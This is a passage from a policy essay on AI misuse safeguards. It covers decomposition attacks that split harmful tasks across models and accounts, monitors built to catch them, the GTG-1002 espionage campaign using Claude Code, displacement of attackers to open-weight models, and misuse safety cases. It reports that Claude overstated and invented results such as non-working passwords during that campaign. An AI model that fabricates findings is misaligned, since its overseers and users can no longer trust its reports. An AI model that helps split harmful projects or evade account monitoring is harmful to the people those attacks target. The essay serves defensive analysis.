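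The jump from 3% to 43% overstates what Opus adds, because an attacker could have picked a better weak model. Mixtral 8x7B had a 25% success rate without help, and the best pair, Opus with Mistral 7B, reached 50%, so Opus adds about 25 percentage points over the best option without it. GPT-4, rather than security experts, graded the programs. Success generally rose with the ability of both models, so better open-weight models raise the baseline and also benefit more from a strong model's harmless help.

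The two models don't have to work on the task together. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on a guarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the gap in harmful ability between the open-weight model and an unrestricted strong model.

### Measuring what the answers add up to

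If every answer is acceptable, counting unacceptable ones gives zero however much the attacker has learnt. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose measuring what the attacker can infer from all the answers together. They take a question the model shouldn't answer and compare the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the exchange:

leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

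With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence from 25% to 90% gives a leakage of 1.15. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is ninefold but gives a leakage of only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer.

Like capability gain, this measure starts from what the attacker could already do, but it is hard to use outside a laboratory. The attacker in these experiments was itself a language model, so the researchers could read its confidence directly, which no developer can do with a customer. Glukhov and colleagues also prove that any defence that limits leakage makes the model less useful to honest users, because the same facts are useful to them and to attackers.

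### How much splitting helps

To measure how much splitting a task helps, researchers need questions that a weak model can't answer and a strong model refuses to answer. Few existing tests meet both conditions. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the WMDP questions without refusing, so there would be no need to split those questions.

Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions to be more harmful, then kept the 4,042 on which three strong models with little refusal training agreed about the answer. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these. The researchers then removed the ones that weak models could answer and some near-duplicates, which left 50 biology questions.

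The table shows the share of these questions that an attacker answered correctly, using a small open-weight model to split each question and combine the answers. Refusals count as wrong, so scores can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best splitting method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
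| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Splitting was most useful against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. The attacker gained about 25 points there, not 49, because the weak model alone scored close to chance. GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the parts of the split tasks, so many of them didn't look harmless enough.

Splitting reduces accuracy, an effect comparable to the jailbreak tax. On WMDP questions that GPT-4.1 did not refuse, splitting did worse than asking directly, presumably because the small model chose poor sub-questions or combined the answers badly. Splitting the refused questions into more parts raised the score.

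The test had only fifty questions, and their "correct" answers were the ones that three models agreed on. The attacker could also choose from a list of possible answers, which someone planning a real project would not have. The gains were smaller on a set of 15 hacking questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### Defences that remember earlier requests

The obvious response is to judge requests together, but this works less well if an attacker spreads them over several accounts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to request each part of a certain project. One such request raises the odds that the user is an attacker to only about 1 in 50,000. Ten from the same account multiply the original odds by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, which raises the probability to about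 1%. Twenty raise it to about 91%. If the attacker spreads the twenty evenly over ten accounts, each account's odds rise only fourfold, to about 1 in 25,000.

The calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, which isn't true for a specialist. A toxicologist who sends one of the twenty requests may well send the other nineteen in a normal month.

Brown and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, which stores up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests and has a language model read them together. They scored detectors by the chance of ranking a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 50% is guessing. An off-the-shelf classifier that read requests one at a time scored 60% on split tasks and 71% on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 76% and 89%. Adding memory raised the trained classifier's score on split tasks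 only to 79%, but raised a larger model's from 71% to 86%. All versions produced many more false alarms when harmful requests made up a small share of what a user sent.

*Magnet* (2026) adds up what a user has obtained across conversations, which is closer to what Glukhov and colleagues wanted to measure. *TwinGate* (2026) looks for related requests in traffic that the developer can't trace to particular users.

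Monitoring across accounts is harder. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built an attack in which OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b planned solutions to hacking exercises and delegated the pieces to GPT-5.2 agents that weren't told the purpose. The open model solved none of the exercises alone, but 37–40% with the agents. An ordinary monitor caught this attack only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

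One defence groups similar requests from different accounts and has a language model examine the suspicious groups. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, it caught 65.8% of attacks, compared with 55% for an ordinary monitor, and both wrongly refused 1.47% of harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it, so some attackers counted as caught may already have had most of what they wanted.

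The false-alarm rate is also a serious problem. It is about 30 times the rate at which Anthropic's 2026 classifier system refused real traffic, although the two figures count different things. The advantage over an ordinary monitor also shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and attacks are presumably much rarer in real traffic than one conversation in 100.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) explains why better software can't fully solve this problem. If three accounts each request one part of a harmful project, they may belong to three strangers or to one person who combines the answers at home. The developer's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor must treat them alike.

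Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on 91 tasks, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same kinds of help and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Every defence either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. An attacker who could try again and learn from each refusal succeeded 99.4% of the time.

This result assumes that the attacker can keep opening accounts that nobody can link to each other. A developer can make that harder, for instance by checking identities before giving access to the strongest models. Identity checks are therefore useful well beyond trusted access programmes, despite the burden on honest users.

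### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that AI had done 80–90% of the work in an attack. The company identified the attackers, which it calls GTG-1002, as a Chinese state-sponsored group. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

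The group's own software kept the overall plan and gave separate Claude agents small technical tasks that each looked legitimate alone. People chose the targets and, by Anthropic's estimate, stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points per attack.

Besides splitting the work into small tasks, the operators claimed to work for genuine security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic describes the combination as jailbreaking. The two tactics call for different remedies, because checking who employs a user can expose the false claim but doesn't show what a series of small tasks achieves together.

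Anthropic says it eventually detected the activity because it was sustained. At its peak the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later.) Investigators spent ten days mapping the operation and closed accounts as they found them. A more patient group would have been less conspicuous. As Brown and colleagues note, Anthropic doesn't specify how the group divided its work among different identities, so the case doesn't show whether monitoring works against accounts with no visible connection.

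Outsiders mainly questioned how autonomous the attack had been. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that Anthropic had played down the human role, perhaps as marketing. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes similar scepticism, and heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* questions whether Anthropic had uncovered and stopped a largely autonomous attack.

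Anthropic's own account supports some of this. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. The 80–90% figure is very hard to verify without Anthropic's records. The critics didn't focus on whether the group split its tasks, but the evidence that it did also comes from Anthropic.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, so it mostly gained labour from Claude. A small gang would gain more from the same setup because, unlike a state agency, it usually can't hire people to do that work. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that orchestration has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones.

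### Judging a user's whole history

A developer that judges users by their history has to store that history, and many businesses already objected to Anthropic storing data for 30 days. Comparing accounts is more intrusive, because the software has to search one customer's conversations for links to another customer's.

People whose honest work resembles the harmful project are most at risk of false suspicion. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), which concerns attempts to copy a model through many accounts, points out that a customer benchmarking a model from ten accounts looks just like someone copying it, and calls monitoring "a filter, not a wall". In biology, a research group whose members share a project would look much like one attacker with several accounts.

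The developer should therefore question a user with a suspicious history before banning them. It could send further requests on the subject to a weaker model until the user has explained the work or joined a programme for verified researchers. An attacker can lie, but the lie has to fit everything they have asked so far, which is harder than justifying a single request.

A customer's history is least useful when the rest of the project happens elsewhere. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the developer of Opus would have seen only a customer requesting secure programs, because the harmful step took place on a model that anyone can run at home. Anthropic likewise says that it could see only the Claude side of the GTG-1002 campaign. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the company shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate,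 about the operations it disrupts. This helps other companies recognise attackers who have already been caught. To connect two halves of a project that each look innocent, companies would have to compare the records of ordinary customers, and the loss of privacy would be hard to justify except to prevent the gravest harms.

When an attacker divides a project between models, the strong model's developer has more control over the hard parts than over the user's history. The attacker needs the strong model only for work that weaker ones can't do. A classifier can block any of that work that has few legitimate uses, even without knowing the user's purpose. But if all of it is ordinary programming or chemistry, the requests give the developer no grounds to refuse.

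## What attackers do when their best route is closed

When a developer blocks part of a harmful project, the person behind it can give up, wait, or switch to another method, target or tool. Criminologists call this switch displacement. Displacement is an old objection to locks, cameras and police patrols, and it also applies to AI safeguards, since someone blocked on one model can try another.

Closing one route can also reduce harm through others. If a town puts cameras in one car park, thefts may also fall in the car park next door, because thieves don't know how far the cameras reach or decide that the whole area has become too risky. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits. To measure the cameras' net effect, the town has to take the thefts prevented in the first car park, subtract those that moved elsewhere, and add those prevented nearby.

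### One good route is enough

Attackers start with an advantage, since a single good route is enough for them. Suppose a system has ten good routes, and the developer succeeds in closing each with a probability of 95%, independently of the others. The chance that it closes all ten is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so four times in ten, at least one good route is still open to an attacker who can find it.

Once an attack is under way, the advantage can pass to the defender, who only has to notice one step. If breaking into a network takes 20 steps, and each carries a 10% risk that someone notices, the intruder gets through unnoticed only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). When an intruder works through a developer's service, both the developer and the victim are watching. Switching to a downloaded model removes the developer's oversight, so it can make the intruder harder to catch even when the model is a worse tool.

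### Hijackers after 1973

American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell sharply. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler wanted to know what the hijackers did instead. Enders explains in the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* that he and Sandler assumed a terrorist group manages scarce resources much as a business does, and moves to similar kinds of attack when one kind starts to require more resources.

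In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) analyzed quarterly counts of each type of international terrorist attack from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical model predicts the count for each type from recent counts of all types, so it can detect, for example, a rise in kidnappings after hijackings fall. They then tested whether the counts changed when governments introduced each of six policies.

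The metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks involving diplomats, but kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges all increased. Enders and Sandler also found types of attack that rise and fall together, so a measure against one should also reduce the other. Their data therefore contain both displacement and something like diffusion.

The number of attacks can be a poor guide to the harm. According to the NSF, the US science funding agency, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking buildings to attacking people, there may have been fewer incidents but the harm to people was greater. If a measure prevents ten attacks that would each have killed one person, and the attackers respond with four that each kill three, there are six fewer attacks but two more deaths.

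This kind of study has no comparison group, so anything else that changed in 1973 could be mistaken for an effect of the metal detectors. The more reliable finding is that the detectors reduced hijackings, because it is hard to carry a gun past one. The finding that other attacks rose *because* hijackings fell depends more on the model.

The detectors also covered a whole country's airports, while a developer's safeguards cover only its own system. Because safeguards vary so much between companies, attackers face something closer to a country where only some airports have detectors.

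### A drug market recovers

In mid-1995, the US government disrupted the supply of ingredients for methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, followed what happened to the market and to the people who used the drug:

| Measure | Change after the disruption |
|---|---|
| Price | Tripled |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
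| Admissions for treatment | Fell 35% |
| Use among people under arrest | Fell 55% |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No evidence of a substantial fall |

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs after 18 months. The disruption worked so well because a few distributors supplied much of the market. Its effect wore off because producers eventually found other sources.

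The measure did some good, even though the market ended up about where it began. Hospital admissions fell for a time, and the admissions avoided that year weren't just postponed. A temporary measure can be worth having if its drawbacks are reasonable, but it shouldn't be mistaken for a permanent one.

Later controls had a different weakness, which was that production could move to other states. Many US states restricted sales of the medicines that small laboratories used, but at different times, so researchers could compare states that had acted with states that hadn't yet. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, estimate that the rules reduced the number of laboratories in a state by 36%. Some states went further and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker found no evidence that this affected the price of the drug. They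 conclude that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories but, for this reason, are unlikely to change use much.

Controls can also change who the producers are. Small producers had dominated the Czech methamphetamine trade. *The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* reports that organised crime and foreign nationals became more involved, while the rate of arrests didn't appear to rise. AI safeguards could have a similar effect if they stop amateurs but not professionals. That would still be a good result in biology if the main worry is that a model turns amateurs into experts, but a much poorer one in hacking, where professionals already do a great deal of damage.

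### A hundred crime-prevention projects

Terrorists and drug producers are unusually determined, so those two cases may make displacement look more common than it is. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) provides the broadest evidence on ordinary crime. The review started with more than 200 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit, for instance by redesigning a place or tightening security. Of these, 102 included a check for displacement or diffusion, or data that allowed one. Most covered more than one place or type of crime, which gave over 570 checks in all.

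| What the offender might change | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement and diffusion each appeared in about a quarter of the checks. In 13 of the studies, Guerette and Bowers could also compare the size of the effects. Where crime moved to nearby places, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount the project had prevented, so the projects still did some good on average.

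*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, concludes from this that displacement is "much less of a problem" than people used to believe. The guide is written for police officers who have to defend their projects against critics, and it leans a little in their favour. For example, it cites an earlier review by Hesseling in which 40% of 55 studies reported no displacement, which means the other 60% reported at least some.

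The overall figures are also the wrong ones to use for AI, because nearly half of the checks looked at neighbouring places, and someone choosing between AI models has no neighbourhood. Those checks account for most of the diffusion. Without them, the results are less encouraging, with displacement in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in only 52 (17%). Changing the method is probably the closest match to changing the model, but only 49 checks looked at that, which is too few to conclude much.

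These percentages don't measure how many offenders switched. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers recorded whether each piece of evidence was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and the results are only a general guide. Some displacement also goes undetected. A burglar who switches to internet fraud disappears from the local burglary figures, so the project that stopped the burglaries looks like a complete success.

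### Who switches and who gives up

The policing guide attributes the mixed results to differences in offenders' motivation, existing skills, and available opportunities. A career criminal is more likely to switch than an opportunistic thief. Those who do switch tend to choose something familiar, because a new kind of crime takes time to learn and carries unknown risks. When banks in New York and Los Angeles improved security at cash machines in the early 1990s, robberies there fell, and there was no sign that the robbers had started robbing banks. In Sweden, new identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers looked for a rise in other likely crimes but found none.

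These cases are consistent with those of the hijackers and the drug producers. A cash-machine robber's next option was much worse, since robbing a bank is harder and more dangerous. Terrorist groups already knew how to carry out several other kinds of attack. The drug producers took months to find new suppliers, then resumed production.

By these standards, people who misuse AI are easy to displace. They can switch to another model, which they also instruct by typing, so nearly everything they have learnt carries over. They don't need a powerful computer to run an open-weight model, because companies sell access to these models over the internet. Refusals probably stop some people who act on impulse, such as a teenager who asks a chatbot for malware out of curiosity and loses interest when it refuses. They will do much less against a ransomware gang. How much they hinder the gang depends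 on how good the next model is.

### How far behind the substitutes are

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The testers gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared its success rate with those of earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

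The testers also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Breaking into it requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this longer task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the results from the short tasks, because it has far fewer networks than tasks and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

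Others have made similar estimates. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research timed security professionals on hacking tasks and related their times to the models' success rates. The research group Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. Later in 2026, Epoch's Barry used a hacking-only version of the index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and found that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was the best with open weights.

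| Estimate | Subject | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | 5.7 months |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |

AISI's figures suggest that the lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Barry's figure is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lag has grown again. The lag seems somewhat longer for hacking than for general ability.

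A lag in months leaves out how much worse the older model is. Lyptus also estimated that since 2024, the length of hacking task that the best models can complete half the time has doubled every 5.7 months, which happens to equal its estimate of the lag. If both are right, an open-weight model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can. More generally, the ratio is

2^(lag / doubling time)

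If an open model lags a closed one by six months, and the length of tasks models can handle doubles every four months, the closed model could handle tasks 2.8 times as long. The same lag can therefore be a larger disadvantage when progress is faster.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July, was well behind the leading American models in a joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the leading American models, with their safeguards off, reached step 28.5. On a test with 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, the American models ran code of their choice on an average of 20, while K3 never did.

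An attacker who is free to try again can make up for a model's low success rate. K3 broke all the way into the simulated network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If each attempt by K3 has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 65% chance of at least one success, about the same as a single attempt by the best closed models. But the simulation had no penalty for failure, and in a well-run company, nine failed break-ins would probably set off an alarm.

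Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that, at list prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. Displaced criminals usually have to spend more effort for a smaller reward. A displaced AI user also gets a smaller reward, but pays less per attempt.

### The newest results

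GLM-5.3 came out in August and closed part of the gap that K3 had left. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that Anthropic ran it on the same Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release in April, did so in 56. In another test, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 combined two published flaws into one exploit. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, which cost $20.40.

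Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open-weight models are dangerous, but other testers also found GLM-5.3 to be strong. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. The model refused nothing and completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, about eight months before GLM-5.3.

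Some scores from the same tests may overstate how good the models are at finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model's memory of the original code played a part. A model that remembers the original code can spot a change without being good at finding flaws. Closed models do this too, so it isn't clear whether the effect makes the lag look longer or shorter than it is.

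Meanwhile, the closed models have moved ahead again. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described tests on a much better defended simulated network, in which nobody had planted a way in. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

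OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar abilities would appear between January and April 2027. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warned in July that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the largest recent jumps in capability. Defenders who want to be ready should still plan for January.

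### Blocked answers and copied models

Safeguards may also hold back the substitute models, which would be a kind of diffusion. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that K3 did far better on general tests than on hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, K3 may be weak at hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so the answers it learned from would contain little about hacking.

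There is little evidence for this idea, though it is attractive because it would mean that Anthropic's classifiers limit even attackers who never use Anthropic's models. The accusation is unproven, and K3 might be weak at exploits because exploits are difficult. GLM-5.3 did much better on the same flaws a month later, so if blocked answers did hold K3 back, they didn't hold back every company for long. Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment also weakens the case, since harmless answers alone passed on a good part of the harmful ability.

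### What a few months are worth

AISI argues that the lag gives defenders "preparation time" before similar abilities become available without safeguards. On this view, a restriction can be worthwhile even if everyone knows it will fail. Trusted access relies on the same head start, but defenders can also use the time in ways that don't require a frontier model. A hospital, for example, can replace old machines or practise restoring its backups.

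As a hypothetical example, suppose a new ability would cause ten extra break-ins a month if everyone had it, and restrictions delay wide access by six months. The delay prevents 60 break-ins. If defenders do nothing during the delay, it has no further benefit, as in the drug market. If they repair enough weaknesses to prevent 30% of future break-ins, there will be seven extra break-ins a month instead of ten once the delay ends. After another 20 months, the repairs will have prevented as many break-ins as the delay did, and they will continue to prevent three a month.

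So the value of the delay depends heavily on whether anyone uses it to repair flaws. Mozilla repaired hundreds in a single version of Firefox, but most of the flaws that Anthropic's partners have found are still unrepaired.

The opposing view is that restriction mostly burdens honest people, and Talos takes this view of refusals. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, makes the related case for open models in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. After his company's experience with GLM-5.2 during the July break-in, he argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions.

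Henry Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, calls this overstated in the same article. He points out that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is the strongest reason to want a delay, but it also supports part of the complaint about burdens. If a closed model refuses a hospital's request during an attack, the hospital is the least able to switch to an unfamiliar model that day. Hugging Face could switch because its staff regularly work with open-weight models.

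Several groups have measured the delay, and their estimates are close enough to show that it exists, at least in hacking. The evidence that restrictions burden defenders consists mostly of complaints and single incidents, which show that the burden is real but not how large it is. A fair comparison would require knowing how many hours of work defenders lose to the restrictions and how many attacks the delay prevents.

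The evidence supports reviewing restrictions whenever a strong open-weight model appears, and lifting those that no longer delay attackers. Where closed models are still far ahead, as with breaking into a well-defended network, even a four-month delay could be valuable.

### Where the comparison with crime and drugs fails

A drug producer needs new ingredients for every batch, so a government can disrupt the supply again after the market recovers. An attacker needs to download an open-weight model only once, and copies cost almost nothing to make, so no authority can exhaust or seize the supply. Drug producers also recovered one by one as they found new sources, while an open-weight model is available to everyone on the day of its release. Any control over supply has to come before release, while the model is still held by one of the few companies able to train it. In that respect the AI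 market resembles the drug market of 1995, in which the disruption worked because there were so few distributors.

Substitute AI models also improve over time, while the substitute for a banned chemical stays the same. In tests on Chrome, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, never managed to run its own code, but its successor did two months later. Waiting is unusually attractive because an attacker who waits half a year gets a much better model for free, whereas a burglar who waits for the police patrol to leave gets the same house. Criminals changed the timing of their crimes in about a third of the checks that looked for this, even though they had far less to gain from it.

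But closed models also improve, so an attacker who relies on open weights is always some months behind and has to attack software that defenders may already have examined with a better model. Drug users and hijackers did not face opponents who improved that quickly.

Displacement is also much harder to observe in AI than in a city. Police can count burglaries in the next street, but a developer that closes an account doesn't see where the user goes, and someone who runs a downloaded model at home leaves no record with anybody. Estimates of the lag measure how good the substitutes are, not how many attackers use them. They also cover only hacking and general ability. AISI states that its results can't be extended to other fields, so the lag of four to seven months may not hold for biological misuse.

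## Whether confinement keeps risk low as capability grows

Before a developer can claim that its safeguards keep misuse at a tolerable level, it has to estimate several things, including how far open-weight models lag behind. Britain's Ministry of Defence defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for AI misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't help an attacker much even without safeguards. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model could, and argues that the safeguards prevent it.

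Confinement usually needs a control case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written with researchers at AISI, gives one for a hypothetical developer. It covers novices who work alone, have less than $30,000 each, and spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer must show that its model's contribution to that harm stays below a fixed threshold for as long as the model is available.

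### From testers' hours to expected harm

The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents every stage of the project.
2. Testers try to get them answered. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), which gives a curve for each tester of requests fulfilled against time spent.
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Testers keep their accounts, but whenever they would have lost one, their clock goes up by the time a separate team needed to get a replacement.
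4. Experts estimate how many people make an attempt each year, how long they persist, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the system and with an unguarded version of it.
5. The developer adds the time lost to safeguards. If an attacker would need 10 weeks with the unguarded model and loses 5 to the safeguards, their chance of success after 15 weeks is what it would otherwise have been after 10.

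The expected harm per year is then

*a* × *D* × average of *p*(*t*)

where *a* is the number of attempts, *D* the harm from a success, and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after time *t*, averaged over how long attackers persist. The developer works this out once for a world without its system and once for the guarded system. The difference is the capability gain, expressed as harm.

In an example with invented numbers, 100 people a year make an attempt. Ninety give up after one month, nine after six months and one after two years. Without the system, each person's chance of success is 0.01% × *t*², where *t* is the number of months they spend trying, and each success kills 1,000 people. The unguarded system halves the time they need, and the safeguards then add 50% to that halved time.

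| | Success after 1 month | After 6 months | After 24 months | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No system | 0.01% | 0.36% | 5.8% | 99 |
| Unguarded system | 0.04% | 1.44% | 23.0% | 396 |
| Guarded system | 0.018% | 0.64% | 10.2% | 176 |

The safeguards reduce the gain from 297 deaths a year to 77. In every row, the one person who persists for two years accounts for 58% of the deaths.

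Changing one input at a time shows how much each of them matters:

| Change | Extra deaths a year due to the guarded system |
|---|---|
| None | 77 |
| Twice as many attempts | 154 |
| Twice as many deaths per success | 154 |
| Safeguards add 25% to the time instead of 50% | 154 |
| Everyone persists twice as long | 308 |
| Unguarded system cuts the time needed to a quarter instead of a half | 605 |

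The model's ability moves the result most. If the unguarded system makes attackers *s* times faster and the safeguards make them *d* times slower, the gain in this example is

99 × ((*s*/*d*)² − 1)

and it disappears only when *d* is at least as large as *s*. A developer whose next model doubles the speed-up therefore has to double the slowdown just to keep *s*/*d* where it was. (The square comes from the invented success curve, but *d* has to match *s* whatever the curve.) The number of attempts has less effect per doubling, but experts could easily be wrong about it by a factor of ten.

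The way safeguards delay attackers also matters. Suppose that instead of slowing every request, they force the attacker to spend two months finding a universal jailbreak, which then works without further delay. Although two months is longer than the average attempt, which lasts only 1.7 months, the gain rises to 161 deaths a year because two months is a short delay for someone who persists for two years.

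### How fast repairs have to be

Safeguards can also fail suddenly after release. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing while attackers were at various stages of their projects. The risk rose gradually, since even with the jailbreak the attackers still had work to do, and took three months to cross the threshold. Their hypothetical developer promises to fix its safeguards or restrict access within one month, so it acts in time. The condition is

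time to notice + time to repair < time until the risk crosses the threshold

The three-month figure depends on the settings they chose. They acknowledge that an attack needing only a few requests or a few days could be over before the developer responds, and they leave such attacks as an open problem. Hacking is often that fast. A one-month repair window would be useless against an attacker who could break into a network in under a day, as GPT-6.2 Astra typically did in AISI's simulation. As models improve, projects take less time, which leaves the developer less time for repairs.

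### The general argument

Whether or not a developer does this calculation, its claim that confinement keeps risk low depends on five premises:

1. The developer has identified the residual routes.
2. The effort that testers need predicts the effort that attackers will need.
3. Each residual route gives little capability gain.
4. The developer finds and repairs new jailbreaks before they spread.
5. Premises 1 to 4 stay true as the system improves.

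### Premise 1: routes missing from the list

Even thorough tests of a developer's classifiers won't reveal a channel where the classifiers aren't running. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and that the company had downgraded its own February verdict.

Developers can estimate how many routes they have missed by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 20 routes, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found half of all routes, the total is about 30. The two teams together have found 25, so they have missed about 5. But teams with similar training look in similar places, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

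Neither team will find a route that depends on an ability nobody thought to test. In their example, Clymer and colleagues rely on expert judgement for the claim that the model is dangerous only in the ways already listed. Experts are good at imagining faster versions of known attacks, but their lists are most likely to miss the unprecedented pathways that define OpenAI's Critical level.

### Premise 2: testers and attackers

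Clymer and colleagues want testers who are better than novices at evading safeguards, earn more when they succeed, and own no shares in the developer. Under those conditions, the time one tester takes to evade the safeguards is probably a cautious estimate of the time one novice would take.

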